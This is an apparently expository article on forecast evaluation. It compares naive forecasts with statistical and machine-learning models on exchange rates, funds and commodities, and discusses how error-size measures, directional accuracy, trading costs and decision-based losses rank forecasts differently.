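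Many papers report only the size of errors, so they would not reveal a reversal like the one in M4. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, criticise research on long-range forecasting for ranking models by tiny differences in mean squared error and MAE. They propose that researchers also check whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they help people make decisions.

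### Funds and market indexes

The naive forecast performs better relative to other methods on financial prices than on M4. Chatigny and colleagues used financial data from July 2005 to October 2020, with forecast horizons of 14 days, 13 weeks and 18 months. N-BEATS had been trained only on M4, so its training data did not include these series.

| Method | Daily OWA | Daily MDA | Weekly OWA | Weekly MDA | Monthly OWA | Monthly MDA |
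|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.000 | 7.1% | 1.000 | 2.0% | 1.000 | 0.5% |
| Theta | 0.995 | 49.4% | 0.993 | 53.5% | 0.913 | 61.4% |
| ARIMA | 1.041 | 27.1% | 1.059 | 28.9% | 0.891 | 40.3% |
| ETS | 1.019 | 20.4% | 1.044 | 18.8% | 0.940 | 29.2% |
| Holt's method | 1.081 | 49.6% | 1.116 | 53.9% | 0.931 | 60.3% |
| N-BEATS | 1.191 | 50.7% | 1.056 | 51.1% | 0.961 | 55.4% |

On daily and weekly data, only Theta has a lower OWA than the naive forecast, and its advantage is less than 1%. N-BEATS has the highest daily OWA in the table and the highest daily MDA, but that MDA, 50.7%, is only slightly better than guessing. A coin toss would score about 46%, because 7.1% of the daily outcomes equalled the last value.

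On monthly data, every model beats the naive forecast on both measures, probably because many of the series are stock and bond funds, whose prices rose over the period, and a rise affects 18-month forecasts more than 14-day ones. The two measures still rank the models differently. ARIMA has the lowest OWA, but Theta's MDA is 21 points higher than ARIMA's.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear from the number of tests. Chatigny and colleagues drew 2.6 million test samples from 321 series, so the samples overlap heavily. The researchers also don't report the score for always predicting a rise, which could well match or exceed Theta's 61.4% on the monthly data.

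### Exchange rates since Meese and Rogoff

Economists have known since 1983 that the naive forecast is hard to beat on exchange rates. That year, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the naive forecast, or random walk, with several economic models at horizons of up to 12 months. The models explained exchange rates through variables such as money supplies and interest rates. They didn't reliably beat the naive forecast, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of these variables, which a real forecaster would not have had.

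The result attracted attention partly because, as Ince, Molodtsova and Papell note, anyone with a newspaper could have made the naive forecast. Engel calls beating the no-change forecast on mean squared error the "gold standard" for exchange-rate models. OWA uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, but the naive forecast is best under both when the series is a symmetric random walk without drift.

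The models may struggle partly because the size of the effects is hard to estimate. Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015) point to research that attributes some of the poor forecasts to estimation error. Such error can make even a model with the right variables predict changes that are much too large or too small. They also note that models estimated on data from many countries at once have done relatively well.

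The forecast horizon also matters. Ince and colleagues report that Mark (1995) found some predictability at horizons of up to four years but no systematic predictability one quarter ahead. Later researchers both criticised and confirmed the long-horizon result, while the short-horizon result has held up.

Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual made a broader comparison in 2005, using horizons of one, four and 20 quarters. No model consistently had a lower mean squared error than the random walk, but some predicted the direction of change significantly better than chance. A 2019 update added newer models, such as those based on central banks' interest-rate rules, and found much the same. In both studies, a model that worked well for one currency and period often failed for another.

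In *The unbeatable random walk in exchange rate forecasting*, Moosa and Burns (2014) report that the standard monetary model beats the random walk on directional accuracy regardless of the horizon, the estimation method or the exact form of the model. It doesn't beat the random walk on root mean squared error, and they argue that this should not be puzzling. When other researchers claim that a model does beat the random walk on this measure, Moosa and Burns reply that the model usually includes past exchange rates, so it is largely a random walk itself. In a companion paper, *A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle* (2014), they attribute the whole puzzle to the use of root mean squared error.

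The ranking does depend on the measure, but beating a random walk on direction can be very easy, since even a coin toss can do it. Cheung, Chinn and Pascual used a harder benchmark, a 50% hit rate, although the base rate may be even higher.

Some economists are also more optimistic about the size of errors. Darvas and Schepp (2024) challenge the sceptical view and note that a growing number of studies report successful forecasts, although the conclusions of recent surveys remain cautious.

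### When the naive forecast does predict a direction

Many official statistics give the average exchange rate over a month instead of the rate on a particular day. A forecaster can then make a naive forecast by repeating either that average or the rate on the month's last day. The last-day rate usually differs from the average, so repeating it predicts whether the average will rise or fall.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) compares the two versions. One month ahead, the last-day forecast got the direction right about 70% of the time, or about 20 percentage points more often than a coin toss. Six months ahead, it still beat a coin toss by 6 to 9 points.

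These gains are about what we would expect from a random walk. Suppose a month has 21 trading days with independent, normally distributed steps. Measured in units of one day's variance, the gap between the month's average and its last value has a variance of about 6.5. The further movement from that last value to the next month's average has a variance of about 7.5. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes is therefore

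√(6.5 / (6.5 + 7.5)) = 0.68

Applying the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π from the previous section to this gives a hit rate of 74%. For six months ahead, the same calculation gives 57.5%, which is within the range reported in the Australian paper. A naive forecast can thus have a high MDA on a series whose daily movements are completely unpredictable, because the last day's rate is more recent than the average it is compared with.

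Averaging might also explain a result that seems to contradict the other exchange-rate evidence. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) compared a range of methods on monthly exchange rates from 1999 to 2023. The no-change forecast was among the least accurate, along with two machine-learning methods, and was significantly worse than a simple model that predicts each month's change from the previous month's.

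If daily rates follow a random walk, consecutive changes in their monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25. The simple model could use this correlation to lower its mean squared error by about 6% compared with a no-change forecast. So if the study's monthly rates are averages, its result is compatible with unpredictable daily rates. If they are month-end rates, the result is stronger evidence against the random walk.

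### An hourly test with separate models for size and direction

*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* tests both size and direction on hourly data from June 2024 to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify 927 news articles about US and Canadian monetary policy and combined the results with market data. They trained one set of decision-tree models to predict the exchange rate and another to predict whether it would rise.

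One hour ahead, the best model's root mean squared error was 8.4 times the naive forecast's, and 24 hours ahead it was still 2.6 times as large. The models for direction scored between 63% and 67%, beating both of the study's simple benchmarks at every horizon. The researchers suggest that the news may be more useful for predicting direction than for predicting the exact rate.

However, the way the researchers handled weekends may explain the directional result. The currency market closes for about 48 hours each weekend, and they filled the gap by repeating the last available rate. They also counted an unchanged rate as "not up", so a model that detects closures will get many easy hits. The models could detect closures from their inputs, which included recent exchange rates and volatility.

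A simple rule can illustrate how much this could matter. It predicts "not up" when the forecast period starts and ends in the same weekend closure, and "up" otherwise. For a horizon of h hours, about 48 − h of the 168 starting hours in a week meet this condition. The rule's accuracy is the share of those hours plus the share of rises. The table compares this accuracy with the study's results, counting the naive forecast as predicting "not up" throughout.

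| Hours ahead | Direction model | Naive forecast | Repeating the last direction | Weekend rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 65% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 57.8% | 61.5% | 66% |
| 24 | 63.2% | 48.9% | 57.7% | 65% |

The weekend rule does about as well as the models without using any news or prices. The researchers report balanced accuracy to guard against uneven classes, but one hour ahead, the rule and the model both score about 72% on it. The rule's figure is approximate because it assumes a full closure every weekend and no other gaps. A better test would leave out the hours when the market was closed.

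The comparison also differs from M4, which scored each method's forecasts on both measures. Here, one set of models lost on size and a different set won on direction, so no single forecast changed rank.

### The naive forecast and predictability

Other recent studies also find that complex models struggle to predict how much exchange rates change. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) used four methods that combine many decision trees to forecast the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. None was significantly more accurate than the random walk under the Diebold–Mariano test. Exponential smoothing did worst, largely because its seasonal component added a spurious trend to the 18-month forecast.

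Results for cryptocurrencies were similar. *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability* (2025) forecast five of them, including Bitcoin, up to 30 days ahead. The average percentage errors of sophisticated statistical models were statistically indistinguishable from those of the naive methods. Most machine-learning models did worse, though N-BEATS was competitive.

These studies cover only series that are hard to predict. In *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) tested the same methods on both hard and easier series. The methods included ARIMA, exponential smoothing, several neural networks and XGBoost, which is based on decision trees. No method consistently beat the naive forecast on exchange rates or stock prices, but many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable. Machine-learning models also lost more accuracy than statistical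 models when the data were highly volatile.

The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) likewise warns that a method may predict electricity demand or retail sales very well but fail on bond yields or exchange rates. A good OWA on M4 is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform on currencies.

Beck and colleagues add that comparing complex models only with each other is not very informative on highly volatile series. If one neural network has a 5% lower error than another but both have larger errors than the naive forecast, the naive forecast is still the better choice for anyone who wants small errors.

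## When a correct direction lowers errors or earns money

Complex models often predict direction better than the naive forecast but make larger errors. Someone with a useful signal about direction doesn't have to accept that trade-off, though. They can move the naive forecast a small step in the direction the signal indicates. Whether this lowers the error depends on the size of the step and on the hit rate, the share of directions the signal gets right.

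### How large a step a hit rate can support

Let X be the size of the next change, *a* the step and p the hit rate. Suppose that the series never stays exactly the same, and that p is the same for large and small changes. The naive forecast's error is X. If the predicted direction is wrong, the step increases the error to X + a. If it is right and the change is at least as large as the step, the error falls to X − a. The expected reduction is then

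p × a − (1 − p) × a = a(2p − 1)

If the direction is right but the change is smaller than the step, the forecast overshoots by a − X, which takes back some or all of the gain. Counting the overshoot as zero in all other cases, the full formula is

Reduction in MAE = a(2p − 1) − 2p × average overshoot

With a small step, overshoots are rare and small, so the last term hardly matters. Any hit rate above 50% therefore lowers the MAE if the step is small enough.

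We can check this on the worked example. A naive forecast updated every period misses by 1, 1, 1 and 2, so its MAE is 1.25. Always predicting a rise is right in three of the four periods. Adding 0.5 to each forecast lowers the MAE to 1.00, a reduction of 0.5 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.25. Adding 1 lowers it to 0.75, but adding 2 brings it back to 1.25 because the forecast then overshoots two of the three rises.

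Setting the reduction to zero gives the break-even hit rate:

Break-even p = a / (2 × average of the smaller of a and X)

The table shows the result for normally distributed changes with a mean of zero.

| Step, as a share of the average absolute change | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51.6% |
| 25% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 59.3% |
| 100% | 71.7% |
| 150% | 87.4% |
| 200% | None |

A forecaster who always predicts a typical-sized move must therefore get the direction right about 72% of the time to match the naive forecast. If the predicted move is twice the average change, even getting every direction right isn't enough.

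The best step for a given hit rate makes the outcome equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, because the median minimises absolute error. The next table shows this step and the reduction in MAE, again for normally distributed changes.

| Hit rate | Best step, as a share of the average absolute change | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 46% | 9.1% |
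| 80% | 61% | 18.0% |
| 100% | 85% | 40.7% |

A hit rate of 55% would be valuable to many traders, but it reduces the average error by less than 1%. Even a forecaster who always knew the direction but not the size would have about 59% of the naive forecast's error.

### Zhang's adjusted naive forecast

Zhang (2025), in *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast*, turns this idea into a forecasting method:

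Forecast = last value + direction × (2 × past hit rate − 1) × past average absolute change

The direction is +1 for a predicted rise and −1 for a predicted fall, and can come from any model. Zhang chooses the step that most reduces expected squared error. If the step is a, the average absolute change is m and the hit rate is p, the expected reduction is 2am(2p − 1) − a², which is largest when a = m(2p − 1). With a past hit rate of 55%, the step is therefore 10% of the average absolute change. The best step for MAE at that hit rate is somewhat larger, as the table above shows.

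Zhang tested the method on the daily closing prices of seven US shares and Brent crude oil from October 2014 to September 2024. Zhang used the first half of each 2,500-value series to set the step and the second half to test the forecasts. The directional signal came from the FTSE, a London share index. If it opened higher than on the previous day, the method predicted a rise. The table is calculated from Zhang's figures.

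| Series | Hit rate, first half | Hit rate, second half | Step, as a share of the average change in the second half | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 55.4% | 51.4% | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| Boeing | 55.7% | 54.4% | 7.4% | 0.40% |
| Google | 55.0% | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| Goldman Sachs | 55.0% | 56.2% | 4.8% | 0.53% |
| Halliburton | 56.8% | 56.2% | 13.2% | 1.01% |
| Brent crude | 55.8% | 54.4% | 8.1% | 0.43% |
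| Schlumberger | 55.4% | 56.2% | 10.2% | 0.84% |
| Tesla | 55.4% | 51.4% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The adjusted forecast had a lower MAE than the naive forecast on all eight series and a lower sMAPE on all but Google, where its sMAPE was 1.4354% against the naive forecast's 1.4352%. MAE fell by about 0.4% on average, roughly what the theory predicts for such hit rates. Zhang doesn't test whether these reductions are larger than chance would explain.

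The hit rate fell in six of the eight series, and in three of them it fell close to 50%. The forecasts for those three still improved, partly because prices had risen. Apple's average daily change, for example, grew from $0.38 to $1.90, so a step based on the old average was small by comparison. Under squared error, a step helps only if it is less than twice the best step for the test period. If the average changes had stayed at their old level, the steps for Apple, Google and Tesla would all have been too large, and the adjusted forecast would probably have done worse than the naive one. The method therefore needs either lasting directional skill or a very small step.

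Zhang also chose these series because they tended to follow the FTSE, so the results don't show how the method would do on other shares. The FTSE opens about 11 hours after one US close and 13 hours before the next, so the adjusted forecast uses news that came too late to affect the naive forecast, which is just the last closing price. This makes the adjusted forecast better, but nobody who waits for the FTSE to open can still trade at that closing price. Zhang cautions that trading costs may cancel out such small improvements.

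### Weighting each hit by the size of the move

MDA counts a hit on a tiny move and a hit on a crash equally. Mean directional value (MDV) weights each one by the size of the actual move. The documentation of mlr3forecast, an R package, gives the formula as

MDV = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ |y(i) − y(i − 1)| × s(i)

Here n is the number of actual values, the sum runs from i = 2 to n, and s(i) is +1 if the forecast gets the direction right and −1 otherwise. Both changes start from the previous actual value. MDV equals the average profit per period, before costs, of a trader who buys one unit when the forecast is above the last value and sells one unit short when it is below. (Selling short means selling something borrowed, to profit from a fall.)

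MDV is in the units of the data, so it has the same problem as MAE when we average it across series. Mean directional percentage value (MDPV) divides each change by the previous value, according to mlr3forecast. The R package fabletools also offers both measures, but its code divides by the new value, so a fall from 100 to 50 counts as 100% instead of 50%.

The weighting matters, for example, when a forecaster gets six of ten predictions right but the price moves by 1 on each hit and by 3 on each miss.

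| | Number | Size of each move | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 1 | +6 |
| Misses | 4 | 3 | −12 |
| Total | 10 | | −6 |

MDA is 60%, but MDV is −0.6, and a trader who followed the forecasts would lose 6. A trader who did the opposite would be right only 40% of the time but would gain 6. The average miss costs three times as much as the average hit earns, so a trader would have to be right 75% of the time to break even.

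The same ten forecasts can improve one error measure and worsen another. In this example, moving the naive forecast by 0.5 in the predicted direction lowers the MAE from 1.8 to 1.7, because each hit lowers the absolute error by 0.5 and each miss raises it by 0.5, however large the move. But the same step raises the mean squared error from 4.2 to 5.05. A step of *a* reduces the mean squared error by 2a × MDV − a², so whether a small step lowers it depends on MDV. Whether the MAE falls depends only on the hit rate, as long as no step overshoots.

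Blaskowitz and Herwartz argue for such measures because the measures reflect the value of decisions based on direction. They also show that the measures are more robust to outlying forecasts than the usual error measures. In MDV, as in MDA, only the direction of the forecast counts.

MDV scores the naive forecast too low. In the formula above, a predicted change of zero never matches an actual rise or fall, so s(i) is −1 whenever the price moves. The updated naive forecast in the worked example therefore has an MDV of −1.25, the same as if it had predicted the wrong direction every time. Its score should be zero, because a trader who followed it would have made no trades and lost nothing.

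Real forecasts can also have different hit rates for large and small moves. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) models the direction of a return conditional on its size, instead of assuming the two are unrelated. Its trading tests deduct 0.1% of the portfolio's value each time the investor switches.

### What trading costs do to the break-even hit rate

Suppose that hits and misses fall on moves of the same average size m, and that trading costs c per period on average. The trader makes money if p × m − (1 − p) × m is more than c, so

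Break-even p = 1/2 + c / (2m)

Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, measured this effect by simulation. They took actual daily prices of corn and soybean futures, which are contracts to trade a crop at a set price on a later date, and generated random forecasts with a chosen hit rate. For each hit rate, they simulated 5,000 years of 250 trading days. The trader always held one contract, either bought or sold short, and paid $50 to switch. The table gives the value of a year's forecasts in 1988 to a trader who hardly minds risk. This value is close to the average profit.

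| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | +$6,421 |
| 60% | +$2,503 | +$18,775 |
| 100% | +$36,975 | +$120,361 |

A coin-toss forecast switches sides on about half of the days, which costs about $25 a day, or $6,250 a year, and accounts for nearly all of the loss in the first row. Adding the trading costs back to the last row gives an average daily move of about $173 for a corn contract and $506 for a soybean contract. With these figures, the formula gives break-even hit rates of 57% for corn and 52.5% for soybeans, which agree with the simulation. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would have lost money on corn and made money on soybeans.

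These averages also depend a lot on luck, because price changes are much larger in some periods than in others. Dorfman and McIntosh note that profits can depend more on when a forecast is right than on how often it is right.

Two signals with the same hit rate can also have different trading costs, because one that changes direction every day requires far more trades than one that stays the same for weeks. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) derives a general version of this result: trading costs reduce the value of the quickly changing parts of a forecast, so the forecast with the lower mean squared error isn't always the better one for trading. Costs also vary over time. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) points out that the gap between buying and selling prices tends to widen just when risk matters most, so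 MDV may overstate what a hit on a large move earns.

### Do more accurate forecasts earn more?

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation* (1991), the best-known study of this question, Leitch and Tanner asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model does about as well on the usual error measures. They concluded that these measures are only very weakly related to profit. They studied forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills (short-term government debt). As Dorfman and McIntosh summarise the results, root mean squared error had no significant correlation with trading profit, and the correlation often had the wrong sign, while directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit.

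Part of this result comes from how such traders behave. If a trader buys on any predicted rise and sells on any predicted fall, the profit before costs depends only on the predicted directions and the actual moves, so the size of a forecast's error matters only if it changes the predicted direction. We should therefore expect profit to correlate with directional accuracy, and the result may not apply to traders who use forecasts differently.

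Dorfman and McIntosh ran a more practical test with three quarterly forecasts of US hog prices: one from an economic model, one from a time-series model and one from university experts. Each quarter, they chose the forecast with the best record over the past year and traded one contract on its predicted direction, at a cost of $50 per trade. They ran the test over the 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992 several times, each time with a different definition of "best".

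| Way of choosing the forecast | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean squared error | $341 |
| Highest past profit | $669 |
| Highest past profit, adjusted for risk | $669 to $911 |

Choosing by squared error earned the least. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average has a standard error of about $260, and the $341 is not clearly different from zero. The range in the last row comes from eight settings for how much the trader dislikes risk, and the best of eight results is likely to be partly luck. The test also didn't include choosing by directional accuracy, so it is stronger evidence against squared error than for MDA.

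*Beyond Forecast Accuracy* (Vancsura, Tatay and Bareith, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for copper prices. It compared statistical and AI models on MAPE and on the results of trading strategies based on their forecasts. In several cases, models with larger errors earned more than models with smaller ones because they predicted the market's direction better. The rankings also changed substantially after structural breaks, which are lasting shifts in how the market behaves.

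The weight such a finding deserves depends on trading costs, the length of the test and the number of strategies tried. In the corn example, costs alone turn a profit at a 55% hit rate into a loss. Length matters because profits are noisy. If daily moves are normally distributed and the hit rate is 55%, the expected hit rate reaches the usual one-tailed cutoff for significance after about 270 days, and the expected profit does so after about 420. On a shorter test, the most accurate model could easily earn less than another by chance. A researcher who tries 20 independent strategies with no predictive power has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the 5% level.

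*Forecasting US Bond Returns* (Arnold, 2014) summarises a study of US bond futures in which a two-factor model was statistically better than a three-factor model, but the three-factor model made more money. The study can be relevant to this debate but shows something slightly different, because "better" meant more stable coefficients and fewer statistical problems, not smaller forecast errors.

Lower errors don't guarantee directional skill. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports 918 experiments on hourly data with networks trained to minimise squared error. Network design made a real difference to the errors, but directional accuracy averaged 50.08% across 54 combinations of model, asset type and horizon, and no combination differed meaningfully from 50%.

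In some markets, smaller forecast errors go with higher profits. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) studied battery storage, where the operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Profits tended to be lower on days with larger absolute and squared forecast errors. The likely reason is that the strategy uses forecasts to set limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a stated price or better. If the forecast price is badly wrong, the order may never go through, even if the predicted direction is right.

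### Matching the measure to the decision

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, state that the right accuracy measure depends on the losses that errors cause the person who uses the forecast.

A stock planner has to decide how many units to order, so the forecast's level matters. Suppose the worked example shows weekly sales, and each unit of surplus or shortage costs $1. Ordering by the naive forecast costs $7 over the four weeks, while ordering by the trend model costs $18, even though the trend model gets every direction right.

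If the series is instead a share price, a trader who buys at 100 because the trend model predicts a rise, then sells at 103 in period 10, earns $3 before costs. The naive forecast gives the trader no reason to buy. In a more extreme example from the Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a trader does better with a forecast that misses by 100 but gets the direction right than with one that misses by 1 but gets the direction wrong. A planner would much prefer the second forecast.

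Even for the planner, MAE and MASE are only right if a shortage costs the same as a surplus. Suppose each missing unit costs $3 in lost sales and each surplus unit costs $1. An extra unit then saves $3 if it is needed and wastes $1 if it isn't, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it is above 25%. The planner should order the amount that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding, which is higher than the median that MASE rewards.

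Some decisions need only a forecast of direction, but the two kinds of mistake have different costs. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* uses a problem with two outcomes and two actions to argue that forecast evaluation should be tied more closely to decisions. In the earlier Pesaran–Timmermann example, the 100 predictions had a hit rate of 66%, below the base rate of 70%. Suppose that every fall costs a business $100, and that it can insure against a fall for $30 a period.

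| Policy | Insurance | Uninsured falls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never insure | $0 | 30 × $100 | $3,000 |
| Always insure | 100 × $30 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Insure after a predicted fall | 40 × $30 | 12 × $100 | $2,400 |

The forecasts still save the business $600. They are useful as long as the insurance costs between $20 and $45. Below $20 it is cheaper to insure every time, and above $45 it is cheaper never to insure.

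Other users care more about avoiding a disaster than about the average error. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats a model's improvement over a benchmark in each period like the return on an investment. One resulting score, the Sortino ratio, divides the average improvement by the typical size of the model's shortfalls. For US economic growth one period ahead, several models reduced the mean squared error more than a survey of professional forecasters did, but the professionals scored much higher than most of them on this ratio because they rarely failed badly. On M4's 48,000 monthly series, by contrast, the methods with the lowest average errors were generally also the most reliable, so a planner choosing among them would lose little by looking only at the average.
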